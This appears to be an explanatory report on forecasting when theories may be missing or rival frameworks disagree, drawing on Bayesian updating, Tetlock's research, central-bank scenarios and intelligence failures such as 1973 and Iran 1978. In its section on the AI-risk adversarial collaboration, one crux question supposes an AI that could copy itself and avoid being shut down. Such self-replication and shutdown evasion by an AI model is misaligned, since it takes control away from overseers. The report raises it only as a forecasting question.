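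*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) considers a physics theory that several separate pieces of evidence seemed to support. For each piece, the model includes a probability that something else explains it, and in several cases no alternative is known. The model's imaginary physicists range from optimist to pessimist and differ only in these probabilities. The middle one uses the same probability that the model gives a new, unsupported hypothesis of being viable. That choice is arbitrary, but because the probabilities are explicit, readers can see exactly where the optimist and the pessimist disagree.

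### How often has the right theory been missing?

History might give a rough idea of how large the catch-all should be. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), used the history of science to argue that people have good reason to expect missing theories. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In fundamental science, researchers have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about as well as the one they accepted, and that later scientists adopted.
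2. There is no good reason to think that today's scientists are much better at this.
3. Today's fundamental theories therefore probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.
4. Scientists often defend such theories by ruling out the rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the likely ones.
5. People should therefore not believe that these theories are true, however well they predict.

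One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance, in which every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might be alike because both grow from the same inherited material.

Critics have challenged the step from what individual scientists miss to what science as a whole misses. Darwin may have missed the idea, but his cousin Francis Galton proposed something close to it within a decade. Ruhmkorff, in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, rejects two replies to this criticism. He also argues that Stanford offers no evidence that theories accepted now or in the future are likely to have rivals nobody has thought of. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report another objection, from the philosopher Juha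 Saatsi, that the argument merely combines two older ones: that evidence can fit several theories equally well, and that many successful theories have turned out to be false. Combining them makes the argument less original without weakening it. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, breaks the argument down in the same way.

For forecasters, the last step matters less than the third. Newton's mechanics is not the final theory, but it still predicts eclipses very well. Stanford also accepts that people can usually think of the relevant alternatives in everyday life. A failed economic or political framework falls somewhere between an everyday puzzle and fundamental physics, so forecasters can't use his cases to calculate how much probability to give explanations nobody has thought of.

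An analyst can estimate this probability from past surprises in the same field. Suppose the analyst finds 20, and in three of them nobody had listed the explanation that experts eventually accepted. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18%, that the same will happen with the next surprise. This estimate may be too high if the sample relies on memory, because people tend to remember the cases in which everyone was wrong.

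### When somebody thinks of it

Once someone proposes a new explanation, it needs its own probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which doctors can then consider separately as a cause of symptoms. The philosopher John Earman described this in 1992 as shaving a theory off the catch-all, the hypothesis that covers every explanation nobody has proposed yet. He worried that later theories would get too little probability. For example, if the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fourth theory starts at 0.6%.

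*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for such discoveries that doesn't need a catch-all. One of its examples is the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever, a link the doctors had not conceived of. Under the rule, new possibilities reduce the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. If an analyst had given two explanations 60% and 40%, and now gives a third 50%, the first two fall to 30% and 20%.

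The rule doesn't provide a way to choose the 50%. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds the assumption that the results of different actions are independent. This determines the full set of probabilities, but only once someone has supplied the probabilities of the newly discovered results.

Even the ratios can change for good reason. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they are planning your surprise party. This new possibility should make an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although you had already considered both. In *Awareness revision and belief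 extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to similar counterexamples by separating two steps: people first work out how the new idea changes the set of possibilities, and only then extend their probabilities to the new set.

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that participants roughly kept the ratios between their old probabilities when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model. The experiment doesn't show that either response leads to better forecasts.

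### The case against giving a number

Some economists conclude that forecasters in this position shouldn't give probabilities. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the odds can be calculated or estimated from a long record, and uncertainty, where the case is too unusual for either. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people who give a probability for a one-off event often claim knowledge that nobody has, and that they should instead work out what is going on and choose plans that would hold up even if they turn out to be wrong.

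The evidence for giving up probabilities consists mainly of case histories. In August 2007, for example, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that the bank had seen market moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a bell curve, even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. The bank's model was plainly wrong, but this doesn't settle whether to give up probabilities. An analyst who had reserved 1% for explanations nobody had thought of, and assumed a one in 1,000 chance of such a day if one of them was true, would have put the odds at about one in 100,000.

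*Scenario planning* replaces the single forecast with several detailed stories about the future. Its best-known success is at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team described a sharp rise in oil prices before one began in October 1973, so managers had already thought about how to respond. Much of this history comes from people who worked on the scenarios, and it can't show how Shell would have done without the scenarios.

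*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is more systematic. Analysts test a proposed plan against many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, and look for changes that would protect it. They often compare plans by *regret*, the gap between a plan's result and the best possible result in the same future. The small example below is for a sea wall, with total costs in millions of pounds.

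| Plan | Little flooding | Moderate flooding | Severe flooding | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Low wall that engineers can raise | 20 | 45 | 60 | 10 |

The wall that engineers can raise is never the cheapest choice, but it never costs over £10 million more than the cheapest. The planners don't need a probability to see this. They may still want one, because the ordinary low wall has a lower expected cost if severe flooding is unlikely enough. If the only other possibility is little flooding, the break-even chance of severe flooding is 20%. One advantage of the method is that judging whether the chance is above or below 20% is easier than estimating it exactly. However, leaving severe flooding out of the table would make the ordinary low wall look best, so the method doesn't protect against futures that nobody thought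 to include.

### The Bank of England tries scenarios

The Bank of England has recently tried publishing scenarios in place of a forecast. In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting after several years of large errors. According to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024), he advised the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and add scenarios about current risks. He also wanted it to drop its fan charts, which use shaded bands to show how likely different outcomes are, and describe uncertainty in words. He was also concerned that updating the forecast a little each quarter could make the Bank slower to recognize larger structural changes.

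The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) included a central projection alongside scenarios. War in the Middle East then drove up energy prices, and the Bank's April report contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, examined the decision in a June speech, *Central reservations* (2026). He said the only other recent case was in May 2020, when the Bank published a single illustrative scenario.

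Taylor welcomed scenarios as an addition but argued that they cannot supply a probability distribution or replace a view of what is most likely. He said that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there," meaning that the uncertainty remains whether or not the Bank charts it. The April scenarios varied both the energy shock and the response of wages and other prices, so readers could not separate their effects. Bank staff had used a probability to build the most severe scenario, setting its energy prices at about the 95th percentile implied by options markets. Taylor suggested that the Bank could publish guidance on how likely its scenarios are.

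By November the Bank of England had resumed publishing a central projection, along with two scenarios and simulations of how interest rates might respond in each. Inflation had reached 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to be about 5% by mid-2027. The mildest April scenario, as summarised by Reuters (2026), had inflation peaking at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. That scenario now looks too mild, but the Bank published no probability for it, so nobody can say how much this should count against the April report. The scenarios may still have helped the committee prepare, which a forecast score would not measure.

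### The case for numbers, and for ranges

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman think forecasters should give numbers even when they are very unsure. Someone who writes that a government "could" fall is right whatever happens, so nobody learns anything from the outcome. A forecast of 30% can be scored alongside many others. Using data from a large forecasting tournament, Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues found in 2018 that rounding numerical forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, so the finer numbers contained information. But the tournament's questions had clear answers that usually arrived within about a year. The result is good evidence against vague language on such questions, but little evidence about events that nobody has thought to ask about.

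With *imprecise probability*, a forecaster gives a range instead of a single number. The width of the range depends on the catch-all's share. Suppose the named models give an event a 5% chance and the catch-all has a 10% share. The event might be impossible or certain if the catch-all is true, so its overall chance lies between 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% and 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%. That range is still useful, but after the surprise in the earlier example raises the catch-all's share to 85%, the range runs from about 1% to 86%. The 85% figure assumes that the surprise had a 0.05 chance under the catch-all. If the forecaster assumes nothing about that chance, the range is even wider.

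A range shows more clearly than a single number how much the forecaster doesn't know, but it is harder to use and to score. A range of 1% to 86% gives little help to someone deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. A forecaster who always gave 0% to 100% would never be wrong, so a scoring method has to penalise width, and there is no obvious rate for the penalty. A forecaster who needs a single number can use a baseline as the probability of the event if the catch-all is true. If similar events have happened 30% of the time, the forecast after the surprise is 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 26%. Publishing the range as well shows readers how much that figure depends on the baseline.

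## How should forecasts be made when experts hold rival frameworks?

Experts can also disagree about explanations that are already on the list. Philip Tetlock spent two decades studying how people with rival views forecast politics. He asked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism to estimate the probabilities of outcomes in and outside their fields. By the time the study ended in 2003, he had analysed more than 82,000 forecasts, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so someone who knew nothing could give each answer a probability of one third.

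The experts did only slightly better than that, and specialists were no more accurate than well-read people from other fields. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book that reported the results, Collins notes that simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts. More sophisticated statistical models beat them by much more.

The experts' accuracy depended little on which theory they believed, but it did depend on how they used it. Tetlock placed the experts on a scale between *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere. Foxes draw on many smaller ideas, some of them conflicting, and distrust grand theories.

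Foxes had better calibration and resolution than hedgehogs. Caution alone would not have improved their resolution, so the foxes must have known something about the particular cases. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own fields. But even the foxes did worse than the statistical models, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound, and all the experts were working alone.

### What experts did when events went against them

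In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists what would happen to the Soviet Union over the next five years. Few expected the Communist Party to lose power. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines how experts reacted when forecasts like these failed and how well their defences protected their beliefs. He recorded seven such defences across his work. The examples in the table are illustrations.

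| Defence | Example | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were never met | The forecast assumed that reforms would continue, and they stopped | The expert stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | A leader died suddenly | The framework never claimed to cover such shocks |
| It almost happened | The hardliners' coup in Moscow in 1991 nearly succeeded | Independent evidence shows that the outcome was close |
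| The timing was off | Quebec will still leave Canada, but later | The original forecast allowed for a range of dates |
| Politics is unpredictable | No theory could have foreseen the result | The expert's original probabilities were cautious |
| It was the right mistake | Overestimating Soviet strength was safer than underestimating it | The question is whether the policy was wise |
| Unlikely events sometimes happen | The forecast was 5%, which isn't zero | Such events happen about as often as the expert said |

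Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. Before the outcome, he asked them how likely an event was if their own view was right, how likely it was if the main rival view was right, and how confident they were in their own view. Bayes's rule then gives the confidence they should have once the outcome is known. The calculation uses only the experts' own numbers, so they could not object that Tetlock was judging them by somebody else's theory.

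Suppose an expert is 80% confident in framework A, which gives an event a 5% chance, while rival framework B gives it 50%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence in A should fall to

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.29.

In *Expert Political judgment*, another set of notes on the book, Collins reports that when outcomes surprised them, foxes shifted their confidence by about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by only 19%. In this example, the fox would end up about 50% confident in A and the hedgehog 70%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed. They were also more prone to hindsight bias, remembering their old forecasts as closer to the outcome than they had been.

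### When a defence is fair

Abandoning a good theory after one failure is often a mistake. In the 1840s, the planet Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune very near that spot in 1846. He later blamed another unseen planet for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. Both times, Le Verrier protected his framework with a version of the outside-shock defence. This was respectable because he said where to look, so observers could show that he was wrong.

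The timing defence can be reasonable at first but weaken with time. Suppose one framework gives a regime a 90% chance of falling within 20 years, with the same risk each year, which implies a 44% chance within five years. A rival framework gives only a 5% chance in any five-year period. If the regime survives the first five years, the evidence favours the rival by 0.95/0.56, or 1.7 to 1, so it is reasonable to answer that the fall may still come. If it survives all 20 years, the ratio rises to about 8 to 1.

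Good evidence sometimes supports the near-miss defence too. Anyone who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum in Quebec, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. But a near miss should also worry those who forecast correctly, since they were nearly wrong. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed were keener on these arguments than experts whose forecasts had come true, which suggests that many were using them selectively.

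He also rescored the forecasts to give partial credit for some of the defences. This narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but did not close it.

### A test that both sides accept beforehand

Rival camps can avoid much of this argument by writing down their probabilities first. Take the same event, to which framework A gives 5% and framework B gives 50%, and an observer who thinks the two frameworks equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the odds become

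(0.50 / 0.05) × 1 = 10 to 1 in favour of B.

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares the probability of what happened under each framework. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9 to 1 in favour of A. The test is lopsided because the event has only a 50% chance under B, so its absence is only mild evidence against B. If the event failed to happen in four separate questions with these same probabilities, the combined ratio would favour A by 13 to 1.

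This works only if both sides commit to specific probabilities beforehand. Suppose A's supporters had written only that the event "could" happen, then explained afterwards that they had meant about 30%. The ratio would fall from 10 to 1.7, and the observer would learn very little from the test. The two sides also need to agree on a deadline and on what counts as the event, or they will argue about those instead.

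Forecasts can help decide between two frameworks only on questions where the frameworks give different probabilities. If both give an event 30%, the outcome favors neither, however important the event is. A likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favor of B shows only that B predicted better than A, and B could still be wrong.

### Combining frameworks before the test

People often have to decide before such a test can be run. Suppose A gives another event 2% and B gives it 60%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines two common ways to combine these into one forecast, *linear pooling* and *logarithmic pooling*. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives 31%.

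Logarithmic pooling averages the log odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 2% becomes 0.0204 and 60% becomes 1.5. Their natural logarithms are −3.89 and 0.41, which average −1.74. Converting this back gives odds of 0.175, or a probability of about 15%.

The two methods differ most when one forecast is extreme. If A lowered its forecast from 2% to 0.01%, the plain average would barely change, from 31% to 30%, but the average of log odds would drop from 15% to about 1%. This sensitivity is useful if A's supporters have good reason to be so sure, but it also lets hedgehogs defending a failing theory nearly override the other forecast.

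*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each of several pooling rules gives exactly the right probability. The table applies its results to the forecasts of 2% and 60%.

| Rule | Combined forecast | A case in which it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 31% | One of the two frameworks is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Average the log odds | 15% | The forecasters have independent evidence, started from 50%, and both doubled the log odds that their evidence justified |
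| Multiply the odds | 3% | The forecasters have independent evidence, started from 50%, and judged it correctly |
| Multiply the odds, correcting for the starting point | 22% | The same, but they started from 10% |

The second row describes a particular kind of overconfidence, in which A's evidence justified only 12.5% and B's only 55%. Multiplying their odds gives the same 15%. The last two rows differ because a forecast of 2% is stronger evidence against the event if the forecaster started from 50% than if the forecaster started from 10%.

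The first row usually fits rival frameworks best. The two camps have often read the same evidence and disagree about how the world works, so an observer who thinks one of them is right should average their forecasts. The weights need not be equal. If the earlier test favored B by 10 to 1, B gets ten elevenths of the weight, and the combined forecast rises from 31% with equal weights to 55%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the same choice for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust. If one expert says 10% and the other says 1%, it recommends 5.5%, whereas averaging the log odds would give 3.2%. An observer who gives each expert an even chance of being right would expect to break even on a bet priced at 5.5%.

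There is also good evidence for the other side. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods using about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, and found that averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities. Moving the result further from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*, improved it again. One theoretical reason, cited in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), is that plain averaging produces forecasts that are, on average, not extreme enough. If several people each know something different, the group knows more than any member, so its forecast should be more confident than the average of theirs.

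But that reasoning assumes that the individual forecasts are already calibrated, which is in doubt when a framework may have failed. It also applies better to a crowd of people who each know something different than to two schools that have argued for years over the same facts.

Even when the average is the right probability for one event, it may give the wrong probabilities for several. Suppose there are ten events like this one, independent of each other within each framework. A forecaster who treated each as having a separate 31% chance would expect about three to happen, a total that neither framework predicts, and would put the chance of none at 2% and of exactly three at 27%. But if A is right, probably none will happen, and if B is right, probably about six will. The true chance is 41% for none and only 2% for exactly three. When a forecast depends on several events, the safer method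 is to work out the consequences under each framework first and then average them.

### An attempt to settle a dispute about AI

The clearest recent attempt to bring two such camps together involved *superforecasters*, a group identified in Tetlock's later research. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, generally about geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. After each year, it named roughly the most accurate 2% of its several thousand volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. Ranking at the top of thousands is partly luck, but most superforecasters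 stayed near the top the following year.

Superforecasters' success on questions lasting months is weaker evidence that they can forecast the distant future or unfamiliar technology. In 2022, they expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

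Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged properly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in its network.

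The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused human extinction, or a collapse so severe that the world economy or population would stay tiny for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

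The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even that small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Their frameworks differed in ways that go well beyond AI. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct.

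The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. They turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The table gives each group's median answers.

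| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does not | 0.10% | 22.8% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, removing roughly 5% of the disagreement. Other popular questions, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

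Part of the reason is that people's forecasts must equal the average of what they expect to believe later, so someone who now says 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. The two groups also cared about different evidence. A breakthrough or setback in making AI safe would matter most to the concerned group, while the sceptics looked for dangerous technology or harmful behaviour in practice. For both, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. The study did not cover how forecasts would respond to several surprises at once, which might change them much more.

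An outsider could learn more from the METR question than either camp expects to. An outsider who thinks the camps equally likely to be right, and treats each column of the table as a complete framework, would start with about a 12% chance of catastrophe. A finding of dangerous capabilities would favour the concerned framework by 25 to 1 and raise the forecast to about 24%. If there is no such finding by 2030, that would favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1 and lower the forecast to about 10%.

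That calculation assumes that whichever camp is right about 2030 is also right about 2100. The sceptics could easily be wrong about how soon AI becomes dangerous and still be right that humanity survives it. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so much of their dispute is about what would happen once AI could do so.

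## What did intelligence estimates say when their assumptions failed?

Intelligence agencies write their forecasts down, and governments sometimes release them decades later. This makes their failures easier to study than most, because historians don't have to rely on analysts' memories. In several of the best-documented failures, analysts had made assumptions about how a government or an army would behave, and some of those assumptions had once been true.

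### Israel, 1973

Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable its main airfields. It also believed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called these two beliefs "the conception", which rested on good secret sources and for several years described Egyptian policy correctly.

In October 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, told his commanders to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had, without trying to match Israel's air force. In an attack plan published by the Israel State Archives, Egyptian troops cross the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles and halt at a set depth, while Syria attacks the Golan Heights. The Israelis were right that Egypt still could not win control of the air, but Egypt no longer needed to, a structural break that nobody could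 have found by checking its stock of aircraft.

Events in the spring of 1973 had also seemed to confirm the conception. Reports of a coming attack led Israel's chief of staff to put the army on alert. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, said war was unlikely, and none came. But peace that spring was just as likely if Egypt was not yet ready to fight as if it was unwilling to, so it did little to support Zeira's view.

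By early October, Egyptian and Syrian forces were massing near the front lines. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that the army reprimanded an intelligence officer who warned that Syria would attack. On the afternoon of 5 October, a secret message indicated that an attack was imminent and that Soviet diplomats and their families were leaving Syria, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. Military intelligence explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and the Syrian ones as defensive. In its summary that day, it listed dozens of signs of preparation for war but still rated the probability of war as low.

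A firm warning arrived early the next morning, but it put the attack at 6 p.m., and Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the surprise, found that the warning was too short for an orderly call-up of the reserves and that the four-hour error made this worse. It blamed the intelligence chiefs' "obdurate adherence" to the conception and Zeira's assurance that he could give ample notice of a war.

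Historians disagree about how much the conception explains. Uri Bar-Joseph puts more blame on individuals, especially Zeira, and argues that Israel's best source in Cairo had reported Sadat's change of policy. Zeira maintained that this source was a double agent. Yigal Kipnis emphasises the politicians, who wanted to put off negotiations with Egypt until after an Israeli election. Egyptian secrecy also played a part. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93 percent of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur* reports that only 18 of 281 captured officers had known of the attack two days beforehand. According to JTA's *Second Agranat Committee Report Cautions Against Too Much Criticism of Army Intelligence*, the commission warned in its second report against blaming the intelligence branch too heavily.

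### Israel again, 2023

Hamas surprised Israel with an attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. The Israeli army published summaries of its inquiries in February 2025. According to Dawn's *Israeli military admits 'total failure' on Oct 7* (2025), the army had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, that better living conditions in Gaza would make it less willing to fight, and that Israel would have ample warning if this changed. DW reports that the inquiries also found that Hamas was encouraged by the outcome of a short war in 2021. Planners had expected an invasion to cross the border at up to eight points, but DW puts the actual number at more than 60. The army knew of a Hamas attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". Ynetnews reports that a general ordered preparations based on the plan, but that nobody carried them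 out. These are mainly the army's findings about itself, and they do not examine political leaders' decisions.

Israel's internal security agency, Shin Bet, published its own findings a few days later. Michigan Public (2025) reports that one of the missed signals was 45 SIM cards coming into use in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The agency noted that this could point to an offensive, but agents discounted it because a similar number had come into use at the same time the year before.

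Whether that was reasonable depends on how likely an attack seemed already. Suppose Hamas always activates the cards before an attack, and also does so on one night a year for some harmless reason. If the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 1,000, the signal raises it to about 27%, which would justify waking the whole army. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the signal raises it only to 0.4%. One earlier false alarm is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a signal, unless the analyst was already almost certain that no attack was coming. (The agency did not dismiss it entirely. Its chief met his deputies at 4:30 a.m. and it sent a small team south.)

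### Iran, 1978

The Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had ruled since 1941 and was a close American ally. US analysts believed that he was strong, that his opponents were weak and divided, and that he would use force if they became dangerous. About two years before the Shah fled, the State Department predicted that Iran would probably have "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s" (quoted in Byrne, 2019, *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*). It also described him as healthy, although he secretly had the cancer that later killed him.

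Protests began in Iran in January 1978 and grew. In August, the CIA study *Iran After the Shah* judged that the country was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". Major Adamick of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote the same month that the government could probably handle the unrest. In September, troops shot demonstrators in Tehran, and in the autumn strikes spread to the oilfields. The Shah left Iran in January 1979. By 11 February, his government had fallen and the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini had taken power.

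The CIA asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist, to find out what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) covers what the agency's analysts had known and written up to early November 1978. Devlin and Jervis concluded that the analysts had stayed optimistic because they believed that the opposition would split and that the Shah would crack down if things became serious.

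Analysts believed that the Shah would use force if the situation became serious, and that the opposition would split. Almost nothing short of a revolution could have disproved either belief. If the Shah held back from using force, analysts took this as a sign that the situation was not yet serious, and an opposition that stayed united could still split later. A draft estimate of 6 September said that the government "has the ability to use as much force as it needs", which was true but did not show that the Shah would use it. The two beliefs also conflicted, since a crackdown would probably have united the opposition.

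Some evidence contradicted the analysts' assumptions. According to the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence November 1978*, a government summary reported in January 1978 that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963. Visitors often found the Shah depressed and uncertain, and the United States was urging him to use as little force as possible. But American officials had little contact with the opposition, or with anyone outside the Iranian elite, and analysts did not know what Khomeini was saying on the tapes his followers passed around. They thought he appealed mainly to people who feared that modernisation was weakening Islam. They gave too little weight to his attacks on inequality and on the Shah as a tool of foreigners, which won over many people who disagreed with him about religion.

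Devlin and Jervis also blamed the way the CIA published its work. Its daily reports were short and focused on the latest events, so disturbing items reached readers one at a time. Nobody wrote a paper whose main question was whether the regime could fall. Even the notorious August study was mainly about who would govern after the Shah.

They still judged the analysts fairly leniently. Given the evidence, they thought it unlikely that analysts could have recognised the danger much before September, although better methods would have improved their chances of seeing it before November. They recommended that analysts make explicit predictions, so that they would notice when things were happening that would have seemed unthinkable a year earlier. They also warned against treating the few people who had been right as better analysts. Most of them had thought the Shah weak for years, and had probably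 predicted trouble before when none came.

President Jimmy Carter complained to his advisers about the quality of political intelligence in November 1978, and newspapers soon reported it. *Policy Perception and Misperception* notes that the complaint implied intelligence was at fault and policy was not. According to Byrne, some diplomats in Tehran had described the religious movement in detail, but much of their reporting went to Washington in forms that senior officials rarely saw, and those officials were busy with arms control and Middle East peace talks. The sociologist Charles Kurzman doubts that anyone could have predicted the Iranian revolution. He argues that Iranians decided whether to join the protests partly by guessing what others would do, so the outcome was unsettled until very late.

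### The Soviet Union, 1989 to 1991

Many people believe that the CIA failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union. The declassified papers support a narrower criticism.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and began to reform the economy and the political system. The CIA's *Gorbachev's Economic Programs* (1988), a National Intelligence Estimate giving the agreed view of the US intelligence agencies, forecast no substantial improvement in the economy over the next five years. In September 1989, a senior analyst in the CIA's Soviet office went further, writing that Gorbachev's long-term chances of overcoming his problems were "doubtful at best" and that the Baltic republics might break away.

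The next estimate, in November 1989, was more cautious. Most analysts expected Gorbachev to continue his reforms over the next two years and keep the turmoil manageable. They thought a violent crackdown was possible but less likely. They wrote that the drive for independence in the Baltic republics would "probably be blunted", but Lithuania declared independence four months later.

In both of those scenarios the Soviet state survived, by reforming or by using force. The CIA's head of analysis rejected both. He saw a significant chance that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events", and the estimate included his dissent.

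By November 1990, the agencies agreed that the old order was dying. Their estimate for the year ahead, NIE 11-18-90, gave rough probabilities for four scenarios, which were not mutually exclusive.

| Scenario | Stated chance | Situation by November 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration short of anarchy | Close to even | The economy shrank, and the central government lost most of its power |
| Anarchy | 1 in 5 or less | Order had not broken down generally |
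| Military intervention | 1 in 5 or less; "much lower" for a coup | Hardliners had attempted a coup in August, which failed within three days |
| "Light at the end of the tunnel" | 1 in 5 or less | Reformers had won power in Russia, but no new union had replaced the old one |

The probabilities are hard to score. If "much lower" meant 5%, the coup would give a Brier score of 0.90. But the plotters included the vice-president and the prime minister, so the coup could also count as civilians imposing martial law. The estimate said that Gorbachev would probably still be president after a year, and he was, although the office had little power by then. In its most likely scenario, the old order's remaining powers and limited reforms would keep the whole system from disintegrating. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, a month after the estimate's forecast period ended.

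The most impressive warning was "The Soviet Cauldron", a memo from the CIA's Soviet office dated 25 April 1991. It reported that military and security leaders were preparing to use force. It said that any attempt to restore dictatorship would begin in Moscow, target the Russian leader Boris Yeltsin first, and set up a committee to "save the fatherland". It added that too few troops were reliable and that "even short-term success is far from assured". Four months later, hardliners formed such a committee and sent tanks into Moscow. They failed to arrest Yeltsin, and some of their units would not act against him.

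The same memo was much less accurate about how soon the country would break up. It said that by the end of the decade, if not earlier, some republics would probably be independent and the rest, including Russia, would form a confederation. In June, a new estimate said that the Soviet Union "in its present form" would not exist in five years. The June estimate gave no probabilities for its scenarios.

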